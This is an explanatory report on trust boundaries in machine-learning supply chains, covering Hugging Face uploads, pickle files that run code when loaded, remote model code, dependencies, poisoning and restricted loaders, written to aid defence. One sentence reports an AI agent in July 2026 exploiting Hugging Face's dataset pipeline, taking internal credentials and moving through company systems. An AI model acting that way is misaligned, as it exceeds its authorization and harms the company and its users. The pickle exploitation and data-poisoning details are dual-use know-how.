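# Trust boundaries in machine-learning supply chains: shared datasets, models and pipelines as an attack surface

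## Who trusts whom when models and datasets are shared

A machine-learning supply chain consists of the models, datasets and software packages that other people contribute to a machine-learning system, along with the services that distribute them. Hardly anyone works without one. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that developers usually adapt an existing one. An attacker who alters one of these shared parts may be able to affect every system that uses it.

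Much of the borrowing goes through hubs, platforms that host models and datasets for their users. Hugging Face is the largest. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker) uses data on 760,460 models there, collected in July 2024. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models at about 2.1 million in January 2026, and *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), reports more than 500,000 datasets and more than 18 million users.

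People share thousands of new models every day, too many to review by hand, and they routinely open files from strangers. Security analysts therefore try to identify where a stranger's file gains someone else's authority, and they call each such place a trust boundary.

### What a trust boundary is

"Trust boundary" is a term from threat modelling, the practice of examining a system's design to work out how someone could abuse it. Analysts usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows what data moves between which components. In Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a trust boundary separates areas of the system with different levels of trust, and analysts often draw it as a dashed red line. For example, there is a trust boundary between the public internet and a private network, and between two separate processes on the same computer. The system may need to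 validate data that crosses a boundary, or sometimes block it.

"Levels of trust" is a vague definition of a trust boundary. A paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues gives the term three meanings: levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, and information about where components run. *Threat Model Thursday*, a post on the threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends, discusses the paper and adds a fourth, in which a trust boundary is where some control separates principals. Shostack + Friends quote the security specialist Crispin Cowan, who defines a principal as any active entity in a system whose access privileges differ from those of some other component it talks to.

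The version with principals fits shared models best, with the complication that a model file does nothing until a program opens it. The program then does whatever the contents call for, using its own access to the machine, so the uploader has chosen part of what happens on a computer they have never logged in to. For supply chains, then, a trust boundary is a point where a system takes input that one party controls and processes it with the authority, secrets or reputation of another. A crossing occurs each time a file or message passes such a point.

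A boundary in this sense can exist without anyone defending it. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* also quotes Cowan, who explains that Microsoft now reserves "security boundary" for a trust boundary it has robustly defended over a long period. The post objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. A later post, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, separates three meanings of "boundary": a conceptual location, the policy that ought to hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy.

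Some parts of the machine-learning supply chain do not enforce trust boundaries. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) observes that PyTorch Hub, which loads models directly from the code-hosting site GitHub, downloads a repository and runs its model-loading code without any automated security scan or integrity check.

Four questions bring out what is at stake at a crossing:

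- Who controls the input?
- What interprets it?
- With which privileges and secrets does the interpreter run?
- What else can someone reach from there?

Access to secrets and access to the network often matter more together than apart, because an attacker needs both to steal the secrets. In the Codecov incident, an attack on a widely used software-testing tool, a script inside customers' build pipelines could read the secrets stored there and connect to arbitrary hosts. Shostack + Friends treat these as two boundary problems, the first harder to fix than the second.

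### The parties and what passes between them

Five parties matter when models and datasets are shared. The uploader is whoever controls the account that publishes a model or dataset, whether or not they are the account's rightful owner. The hub stores what the uploader publishes and serves it to others. Library maintainers write the software that fetches and opens hosted files, such as Hugging Face's transformers package. A library user is a person or program that runs this software. The operator of training infrastructure is responsible for the machines, credentials, packages and storage used for training. The operator and the library user may be the same person at a small company, but at a large one the operator is often a separate team whose credentials grant more access.

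A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. A repository is the folder on a hub that holds one model or dataset and its version history. A version hash is a fingerprint computed from a version's content, so any change to the content changes the hash. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends to the hub in place of a password. Loading means turning a stored file into a working model or dataset in memory.

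Siddiq and colleagues describe the trust among these people as mostly implicit. Library users trust the platform's interface and default settings to fetch and run model code safely, and a good reputation or a high download count makes them more likely to overlook a warning. Platform maintainers trust contributors to follow safe publishing practices. Contributors depend on the platform to isolate and verify what they publish, so each group can reasonably believe that another is doing the checking.

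A hypothetical insurer wants to sort incoming claim letters by urgency. Its engineers choose a language model on Hugging Face and a public dataset of labelled letters, then train the model further on those letters (fine-tuning). They deploy the fine-tuned model and later publish a copy. There are seven trust-boundary crossings between the original upload and that copy.

### Crossing 1: uploader to hub storage

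The uploader controls everything in the repository: the weights, the configuration, the documentation and any accompanying code. The storage system stores and serves these files but interprets very little of their contents, so an attacker has little to gain from the system itself.

Files on the hub gain a reputation from the account name they appear under, and perhaps from a verified badge and a large download count. An attacker who steals a maintainer's access token takes over that reputation, because the hub can check whether the token is valid but cannot directly verify who is using it. The attacker can then reach everyone who downloads from the repository, including the insurer. Tokens do leak, and Hugging Face scans uploads for credentials that people accidentally left in them.

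Siddiq and colleagues also consider contributors who mean no harm but know little about security. These contributors publish unsafe start-up code or hard-coded passwords that somebody else can later exploit.

### Crossing 2: hub storage to the hub's processing workers

A hub's server processes, called processing workers, also open some of the files it stores. They may preview a dataset on a web page, convert a model to another format or look for malware. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Hugging Face checks every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV and uses a separate tool to list suspicious modules in pickle files, and two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan models.

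Each of these programs has to parse a file that a stranger made. A flaw in the parsing therefore gives the stranger whatever access the worker has, and the worker runs with the hub's privileges, not a customer's. The possible damage depends almost entirely on what the worker can reach, since one that can reach only a single file exposes much less than one that holds keys to shared storage. In July 2026 an AI agent exploited flaws in Hugging Face's dataset pipeline, reached internal credentials and moved on through the company's systems, as Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describe.

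The insurer takes no part in this crossing and cannot observe it, but its engineers depend on the outcome, because an intruder with write access to the hub's storage could change files that the uploader had published in good faith.

### Crossing 3: hub to the user's library, by name

An engineer loads a shared model by writing its name in code, usually as the owner followed by the model. The library sends that name to the hub, follows any redirect and saves the files in a local cache. The files therefore come from whoever controls the name at that moment, who may not be the person the engineer had in mind.

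Names don't reliably identify models or datasets. Every model and dataset on Hugging Face has a unique identifier, but Stalnaker observed no owner using one to state which model or dataset their own work depended on. Owners used names instead, which can change, and 596 models had been renamed. In 16,477 cases, developers gave a base model's name without its owner. Someone who writes "roberta-base" presumably means the well-known model from Facebook AI, but 39 other models in the data had the same name.

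An engineer can remove this ambiguity by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its hash. Later changes to the repository then do not affect what the library fetches. Pinning does not protect the engineer if the chosen version was already malicious.

An attacker may also tamper with a mirror or proxy between the hub and the user, or replace the copy in the cache. If the cache is poisoned, the library keeps opening the attacker's version, even offline and even if the original repository is clean. The secrets within reach at this stage include the insurer's access token, which the library may need to send to download restricted models.

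### Crossing 4: file to interpreter on the user's machine

So far the insurer has only copied files. When a program loads them, some files can make it run code that the uploader wrote. Opening a file in the pickle format can execute instructions stored inside it. The library can also run Python files, called remote code, that are stored beside the weights in the repository.

Remote code lets researchers share models that a configuration file cannot fully describe. A configuration file is enough for a neural network built from standard layers, but a research group that invents a new way of encoding word positions must also supply the code that does the encoding. Otherwise, every user would have to rewrite it from the published description. In the transformers library, users allow this code to run by setting the trust_remote_code option. The repository's Python files then run with the same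 privileges as any other local Python process, according to Siddiq and colleagues.

On an engineer's laptop, those privileges cover personal files, cloud credentials, source code and connections to the company network. They may also cover a hub token that can publish under the insurer's name. A thief who takes that token can start again at crossing 1 as a respected uploader. Attacks can spread this way without any new flaw, because each victim's credentials give the attacker access to the next repository.

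Formats that store only weights avoid part of the problem. But Digregorio and colleagues argue that these formats merely shift it, because users still need the code that defines the model's architecture, and getting it from an unverified source carries the same risk of running malicious code.

### Crossing 5: package index to training environment

Fine-tuning also requires software, most of which the insurer's engineers install from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, directly or indirectly. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 such dependencies for the transformers package, compared with 14 for requests, a package that programs use to communicate over the web. A large and shifting group of maintainers and contributors, few of whom the insurer could name, therefore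 controls this software.

The Python interpreter runs all of a program's packages in one memory space, with no barriers between them. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless change in which an obscure dependency sets pi to 3.0 in PyTorch, the training framework, and every other part of the program then gets the wrong value. The same access would let a package alter the function that produces a model's answers.

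Privileges are highest here because the training machines hold the claim letters, the finished weights, and the credentials for the storage where both are kept. One assumption that Microsoft says analysts should challenge is that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code. In practice, the insurer makes that assumption whenever someone runs an install command.

### Crossing 6: data to learned behaviour

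The labelled letters already crossed one trust boundary when a library on the insurer's machine opened the file. They cross another when training begins. The training algorithm then interprets them by adjusting the model's weights so that the model reproduces the labels. A letter can influence the model's later decisions through this process, but it cannot read passwords or open a network connection. The model decides, with the insurer's authority, which claim a clerk sees today and which one waits.

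A dataset can be harmful even if it contains no malware. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Microsoft's guidance *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes training data stores and the systems that host them in the threat model. It advises analysts to assume that both the data and its provider are compromised. Its questions include who can contribute to a dataset, how the company would notice tampering, and whether anyone could trace a bad entry back to when it came in. In one of its examples, a company trains on oil prices from a well-known website, and attackers who break into the website can then change the data the company trains on.

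The guidance presents all this under a heading about changing how one views trust boundaries. Shostack + Friends found that puzzling because they consider a source of training data an ordinary boundary, and think analysts simply need to keep track of all their boundaries. That seems right for identifying boundaries, but the usual defence of validating input at the boundary is a poor fit. Validation mostly rejects malformed input, and a poisoned letter can be well formed and have a plausible label.

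### Crossing 7: trained model to those who deploy or republish it

Once the model is finished, the insurer goes from recipient to supplier. Its claims department, or a partner firm that runs the model, now acts with its own authority on what the engineers provide. When the engineers publish a copy, they become uploaders, and anything they reused from others is distributed under the insurer's name.

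Hostile Python code survives only if the engineers copy the files containing it into the new repository. Behavior that the model learned from poisoned data is stored in the weights, so it can persist when they are copied, even if no one handles a suspicious file.

Stalnaker, following Lee and colleagues, divides the generative AI supply chain into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the final adjustment of a trained model. Developers merge models, reuse a dataset at several points, and train new models on the output of old ones, so the stages do not form a simple sequence. Records of these links are incomplete. Stalnaker could not match 2,501 statements about base models to any known model, or 34,159 statements about training data to any dataset publicly available on Hugging Face. Someone who downloads the insurer's model may be able to trace its ancestry back only one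 step.

### How published threat models draw the map

The three published analyses considered here are not meant to cover all seven crossings, and no analysis has to. A threat model starts with a victim and a set of things the attacker can do, and these choices largely determine which crossings the analysis includes.

Siddiq and colleagues distinguish three parties: model creators, platform maintainers and model consumers. Their attacker has an account on the platform and is either a malicious developer or someone who has hijacked a maintainer's credentials. The paper describes three scenarios. In a malicious fork, the attacker copies a harmless model, alters its code and publishes the result as an improved or compatible version. With a hijacked account, the altered model appears in the trusted repository itself. In an interception, the attacker changes the files on their way to the user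 or in a cache. All three scenarios end at crossing 4, with remote code running on the consumer's machine, and work only if the consumer has allowed remote code.

Digregorio and colleagues drop that condition. Their attacker can make, modify and distribute model files but cannot influence the victim's settings or loading options. If an attack succeeds under these rules even with the protective options switched on, the weakness must lie in the software that reads the file, not in careless settings. They therefore analyse frameworks (the software libraries that write and read models) separately from hubs. For frameworks, they examine whether a format holds a complete model or only parts of one, and whether it stores code or a description in data.

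It also covers model files that arrive by email or shared cloud storage without passing through a hub, a delivery channel that Siddiq and colleagues leave out. But the target is always the loading process on a user's own machine, and the analysis excludes attacks on what a model has learned.

Gao and colleagues map the software supply chain in five levels: the ecosystem of GitHub, Python and PyPI; the projects that offer a service; machine-learning packages such as PyTorch; the dependencies of those packages; and the runtime underneath. They assume that the attacker contributes code to one dependency and that the victim is a company already watching for suspicious system calls and unusual network traffic. The attacker therefore avoids both and targets the model, for instance by weakening its defences or leaking its weights through its ordinary output. This assumption makes the map useful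 because it reveals harm that a search for conventional malware would miss. The examples include no model hub, and hosted models and poisoned datasets come up only as background.

| Crossing | Siddiq and colleagues | Digregorio and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uploader to hub storage | Malicious fork, hijacked account | Malicious upload posing as a legitimate one | Outside the threat model |
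| 2. Storage to processing workers | Scanning as a defence | Scanning as a defence | Outside the threat model |
| 3. Hub to library, by name | Interception, poisoned cache | Outside the threat model | Background only |
| 4. File to interpreter | Remote code | Main subject | Background only |
| 5. Package index to training environment | Mentioned as a means of attack | Outside the threat model | Main subject |
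| 6. Data to learned behaviour | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model | Background only |
| 7. Trained model to others | Malicious fork | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model |

The most consequential gap is in the second row, where none of the three maps shows the hub itself as a victim. The hub's scanners, where they appear at all, are shown only as protection for others. That limit is sensible for research on what happens when a user loads a model or imports a package, but it would be a poor fit for the hub's own security team, whose machines constantly open files from strangers.

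## Pickle model files that run code when opened

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer that opens the file carries them out. At crossing 4, where a program on the user's machine opens a downloaded file, this lets the uploader choose some of what the machine does. A model file could instead be a table of numbers, since a model consists mostly of numbers.

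Python's developers warn in their *pickle* documentation, "Only unpickle data you trust." They explain in source code comments that Python 2.3, released in 2003, abandoned "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to promise safety, and the developers saw no use for pickle that would justify doing it.

### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

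The same comments describe a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine", a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches the STOP instruction. It cannot loop, test a condition or do arithmetic. It keeps objects on a stack, where instructions add and remove them at the top, and in a memo, a set of numbered slots from which later instructions can fetch them again.

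A pickle file stores only the names of the classes and functions it uses, not their code. Python looks up those names in the software installed on the machine that opens the file.

The source code includes a harmless example, a list that contains the same object twice. The object belongs to a class called _Example and has one attribute, "value", set to 42. The table shows step by step how this list is loaded, leaving out memo entries that no later instruction uses.

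| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | list |
| MARK, MARK | Adds two markers | list, marker, marker |
| GLOBAL | Imports the class _Example by name and adds it | list, marker, marker, class |
| OBJ | Creates an object of that class, using up the class and one marker | list, marker, object |
| BINPUT 2 | Saves the object in memo slot 2 | list, marker, object |
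| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary (a set of labelled entries) | list, marker, object, dictionary |
| SHORT_BINSTRING, BININT1 | Adds the text "value" and the number 42 | list, marker, object, dictionary, "value", 42 |
| SETITEM | Stores 42 in the dictionary under "value" | list, marker, object, dictionary |
| BUILD | Copies the dictionary's entry to the object | list, marker, object |
| BINGET 2 | Fetches the same object from the memo | list, marker, object, object |
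| APPENDS | Puts both entries into the list | list |
| STOP | Returns the list | empty |

An attack would begin at the GLOBAL instruction, which imports a class or function named in the file. By default, Python imports whatever the file names, whether or not it has anything to do with models, so an attacker could name a function that runs operating-system commands. The function runs only when a later instruction, usually REDUCE, takes it and its arguments from the stack and calls it. It then runs with the access of whoever opened the file.

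REDUCE is used to restore objects that cannot be rebuilt by copying attributes. The classes of these objects specify a function that rebuilds them, and REDUCE calls it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor, a grid of numbers, that is saved as a file name together with a function that reads the weights from that file. If a pickle file specifies a function that steals passwords, the interpreter calls it in the same way.

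Instructions that alter objects can be dangerous too. SETITEM is harmless in the trace because it changes a dictionary that the file has just created, but a file can also change dictionaries that belong to Python itself. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) built two test files that tampered with one of Python's internal lookup tables. An instruction that contained only a number then fetched a dangerous function.

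### Why people share models as pickles

Kellas and colleagues attribute pickle's spread to convenience. Most machine-learning developers work in Python, which includes pickle, and the format can save almost any Python object. Popular libraries such as PyTorch adopted it. A researcher who invents an unusual layer can save the whole model with one command, and anyone with the same library can open it.

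Many models hardly use this freedom. Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless pickle models made with 16 libraries. For 12 of the libraries, the models imported only three to five different classes or functions. The other four needed far more:

- flair, which analyses text, needed 34.
- PyAnnote, which processes audio, needed 18.
- Two generations of YOLO, which recognises objects in images, needed 28 and 63.

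Some of these extra imports belong to the model itself, such as the part of a YOLO model that detects objects. Others come from records that a library lets users attach during training, such as optimizer settings or the location of output files.

### A malicious upload from 2024

In early 2024 a new Hugging Face user called baller423 uploaded a PyTorch model named goober2. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, opening the file started a reverse shell, which connected the victim's computer to an outside server whose operator could then run commands on it. The hidden code had separate versions for Windows and other systems.

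JFrog, a security company, found the model because it scans new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. Its researchers extracted the code with fickling, a tool for analysing pickle files. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so they suspected that other researchers had uploaded the model.

After the model was removed, JFrog found the same code with different server addresses. The page for one copy, from an account called star23, told people not to download it. Users reported another star23 model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog connected an isolated computer with fake credentials to the attacker's server. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day.

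JFrog counted about 100 models with harmful payloads on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item about the findings, reports that 95 percent used PyTorch and about 20 percent opened a reverse shell. But JFrog wrote that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code. One only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog told Ars Technica that 10 of the models were truly malicious, according to an excerpt in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024). Ten is the better estimate of actual attacks, though all of the roughly 100 models ran code that their users had not asked for.

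In January 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two more models that opened reverse shells, and Hugging Face removed them within a day. Their pickle data became unreadable shortly after the attacker's code, but loading it still ran that code because Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a text file. When the researchers inserted a stray byte just before the STOP instruction, loading failed with an error, but only after the text file had been written.

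### Loaders that permit only listed functions

Python's documentation describes a defence at the GLOBAL step, where a pickle refers to a class or function by name. The interpreter looks up the name using a routine that programmers can replace with a stricter one. The replacement raises an error if the name isn't on a list of allowed names, so a forbidden function never reaches the stack and nothing can call it.

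PyTorch's weights-only mode, introduced in 2022 and made the default in version 2.6, works this way. Its list covers what PyTorch needs to restore tensors and simple values. When Kellas and colleagues tested it on their 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, it blocked every malicious model but also 95 harmless ones. Those 95 were all the models from flair, PyAnnote and the two YOLO libraries. It opened every model from the other 12 libraries.

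Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4 percent), weights-only mode would reject at least one model. Users can add to the list of functions the mode allows, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Flair's maintainers instead set their library to turn the mode off, so its users get unrestricted loading regardless of PyTorch's default.

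PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, lists what a model file may import and which functions it may call, separately for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the model's class, and works out which other classes the model can contain and which functions rebuild them. For flair, it lists 1,186 permitted imports and 62 permitted functions. If a file imports something else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only when the program tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded even though some of their imports weren't listed, because nothing needed their leftover training records.

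PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models, but it failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones. YOLO models account for 44 of these failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute them to inconsistent naming, since a model file may refer to a class by a shorter name than the library does. Qin and colleagues instead attribute them to YOLO models' use of functions such as getattr, which fetches part of an object by name. This problem would be harder to fix, because attackers can use getattr too, and permitting it would weaken the protection.

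Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries that add their own features to standard model classes, so the one-in-five failure rate does not apply to pickle models in general. They also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their analysis tool could process it properly.

PickleBall's perfect score on the 84 malicious models is less impressive than it looks. Earlier scanning studies supplied 82 of them, and Qin and colleagues later found that one of those was harmless. Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners, which look for known signs of malicious content, rather than to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits might be able to combine them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out.

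A restricted loader still runs a stranger's instructions on the user's machine, but those instructions can call far fewer functions. The trust boundary lies between the pickle's instructions and the rest of Python, and its strength depends on the list of allowed functions and the program that enforces it. With PickleBall, the engineer must also trust the library's maintainers, because their code determines the list.

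### Two flaws in weights-only mode

PyTorch's own restricted loader has had at least two serious flaws. Ji'an Zhou showed that one of them let a model run an attacker's code even with weights-only mode switched on, according to the vulnerability database OSV (2025). This flaw became public in April 2025 as CVE-2025-32434. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as vulnerable.

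According to a comment in the bug tracker of the software company Red Hat, the flaw came from an old file format based on tar archives. PyTorch had no restricted way to open these files, and it opened them without restrictions even when the user had asked for weights-only mode. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The Linux distribution Fedora has a patch that adds the fix to version 2.5.1, where weights-only mode now rejects such files with an error.

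Zhou found another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which became public in January 2026. According to GCVE (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory by applying SETITEM, the instruction that stored 42 in the trace, to something other than a dictionary. A file could also declare more or less data than it contained. Either might let an attacker run code. The list of permitted functions offers little protection because the loader mishandles an instruction it allows. NixOS's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* gives 2.10.0 as the first fixed version.

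A developer who could not upgrade from PyTorch 2.1.2 asked on PyTorch's developer forum how to fix the 2025 flaw in that version. The reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* was that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!" This advice agrees with Python's own warning, but it is little help to someone whose job is to try out models from a hub.

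### Files that contain only data

Another solution is to store models in a format that has no instructions for importing or calling functions. Hugging Face released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has been through independent security audits.

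A safetensors file still crosses a trust boundary, because a program on the user's machine has to read a header that a stranger wrote. But an attacker would need to find a bug in that program to run code. An attacker doesn't need a bug in an unrestricted pickle loader, because it calls functions as part of its normal operation.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that formats that store only weights just shift the risk, because the weights still need code that defines the model's architecture. If that code comes from the uploader's repository, an engineer can at least read it before running it, since it is ordinary Python.

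Converting a model to safetensors doesn't necessarily remove the pickle file, because uploaders often keep it for people with older software. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickles had more than 400 million.

### How common pickle files still are

Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of the repositories (9.3 percent). OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of them, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

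Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9 percent of popular repositories in March 2025. The two figures suggest that people publishing new models choose pickle less often, while older pickles stay in circulation. They do not show that use fell by four-fifths in a year, because the March 2025 count included repositories of any age.

Even a new model with safetensors weights can come with a pickle file. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their models in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three that included an extra pickle file containing the fine-tuning settings.

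## Python code shipped with models on five platforms

The transformers library loads safetensors weights whenever available, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. The library includes model code only for architectures that its maintainers have added, so the code for a newer architecture usually has to come from the uploader.

Hugging Face deliberately supports publishing a model with the code it relies on, and its guide *Sharing custom models* shows researchers how. The researcher writes one Python class for the configuration, which holds settings such as the number of layers, and another for the model itself. A single command, described in a related guide, then uploads the weights, configuration and Python files together, without anyone having to approve the code first.

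### From configuration file to running code

Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration class. When a user loads a model like this with trust_remote_code=True, the following happens:

1. The library downloads config.json, a text file of settings. An entry called auto_map lists the classes that the model needs and the Python files that define them.
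2. The library checks that the user has allowed remote code. It then downloads the files and copies them to a folder on the user's machine.
3. Python imports the files. Importing a file runs every statement at its top level, including any that have nothing to do with the model.
4. The library uses the classes to build the model, which runs more of the uploader's code.
5. The library reads the weights into the model.

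The uploader's code starts running before the library reads any weights, and it can open any file that the user can open. Part of the code runs again each time the model processes an input.

A user who sets the flag trusts all the Python code that the library will fetch from the repository. Hugging Face notes in its reference pages that the library fetches the current version unless the user requests another one, so the user may also be trusting code that nobody has written yet.

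According to Siddiq and colleagues, Hugging Face shows users prominent banners on models that need the flag, labels with scan results, and verified badges. A badge confirms an organisation's identity, but it doesn't mean that anyone has audited its code. The example code on a model's page, which people often copy, has no warning next to the flag. Once someone has pasted that code into a script, the flag permits the model's code to run every time the script runs.

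Despite its scans, Hugging Face advises users to check the code and its author themselves, which means opening the files and reading Python.

### How many models come with code

Siddiq and colleagues examined five platforms: Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a group of computer-vision projects. They counted a repository as having custom code if it was tagged "custom_code" or contained a Python file with a name that loading libraries look for. OpenMMLab has its own loading library, so they counted all its repositories.

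They then ran four analysis tools on the code. The last four columns of the table show the percentage of repositories with custom code in which each tool found at least one match.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
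| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | none | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | none | 11.53% |

On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the biggest increases to well-known releases, such as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Llama 4 and Qwen3 that April. After each release, users published thousands of adapted versions, which can spread one research group's code widely, along with any mistakes in it.

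The counts are approximate. Siddiq and colleagues counted any repository with an \_\_init\_\_.py file, which marks a folder as a Python package, so some of these models may load without the flag. OpenCSG's total probably includes many duplicates. About four-fifths of its repositories with custom code appeared in two months of 2024, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute the surge to a new feature that copied repositories from elsewhere.

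### Careless code and malicious code

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many were old scripts or utilities that never run when a model loads. To exclude these, Siddiq and colleagues traced function calls starting from the files that a library opens first, which left 67,009 files, about 52 percent. This method may miss imports that a program chooses while it is running, so they treat their results as a lower bound.

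Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for coding patterns that can make a program vulnerable. Bandit reported roughly 95,000 issues on Hugging Face, of which 78 percent were assert statements. An assert statement stops the program if a condition is false, for example if two grids of numbers have different sizes. Bandit flags them because Python can skip them in one of its modes, but they are rarely dangerous in a model. The most common high-severity issue appeared only 56 times.

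Another 11 percent of the issues were reported as hard-coded passwords. Many of these are probably false alarms, since Bandit's password rules also look for variables with "token" in their names, and in language-model code a token is usually a piece of text. More than 98 percent of CodeQL's alerts on Hugging Face were for comparing secrets in a way that could reveal them through timing. It would be unusual for tens of thousands of lines of model code to do this, so the same confusion might explain some of these alerts.

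Semgrep's results look more serious. Nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of stored objects, mostly with pickle, and another fifth involved eval, a function that runs text as code. Siddiq and colleagues consider these high-impact problems. But the rule Semgrep matched most often was about mixing PyTorch with NumPy, another numerical library, which mainly affects speed and compatibility.

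These three tools find mistakes that someone else could exploit. For instance, if a model's code passes text from a web form to eval, a visitor to the site may be able to run commands. A malicious uploader doesn't need such a mistake, because they can write tidy code that reads a password file and sends it away.

YARA is closer to a test for malice because it searches for traces of known malware. Siddiq and colleagues gave it 7,657 rules, and it matched something in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. But 83 percent of the matches were for a 3D design format, probably by accident, since most of these models generate text. About 8 percent were for signs that a program checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, which malware sometimes does to hide from analysts. In their conclusion, Siddiq and colleagues describe such signs as most of the malicious code they found, but in their results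 section they treat the matches as indicators, not confirmed malware. The second, more cautious reading is better because they do not report confirming that any of the repositories was malicious.

YARA would miss a new malicious program that resembles nothing in its rules, so its results don't show that malicious code is rare. Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, and none of them found anything in the code that runs during loading. These scanners mainly inspect stored model files and do little to check the Python files beside them.

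### What the platforms check and what developers believe

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the platforms' protections as of October 2025. Hugging Face was the only one with comprehensive automated scanning. It scans after each upload, so someone can load a malicious model before the scan finishes. OpenMMLab's maintainers instead review every contribution before they accept it, which is practical for 16 repositories but would not be for a platform with two million.

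The other three platforms offer less protection. PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository. ModelScope warns users about remote code only after the download. Siddiq and colleagues found community guidelines for OpenCSG but no documented scanning or warnings. None of the five platforms fully isolates a model's code from the rest of the user's machine.

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum to learn what developers think of the flag. Many were about getting models to work. Some tools fail to pass the flag on to the library that needs it, and some commercial hosting services don't allow remote code at all. Other developers wanted to avoid the flag, for security reasons or because the rules of a public model ranking prohibited it. Some copied repositories and edited the files by hand.

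The misunderstandings are more worrying. Many users thought the flag only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning and believed that requesting a fixed version also switched on trust, or that switching on trust also fixed the version. The sample can't show how common these beliefs are, since people who understand a setting rarely post questions about it. But a user who thinks the flag only allows access to metadata has not knowingly agreed to run the model's code.

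### Flaws that bypassed the flag

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-4372, on 4 June 2026. A user who loaded a model with an ordinary command could accidentally run the uploader's code, even with the flag left off.

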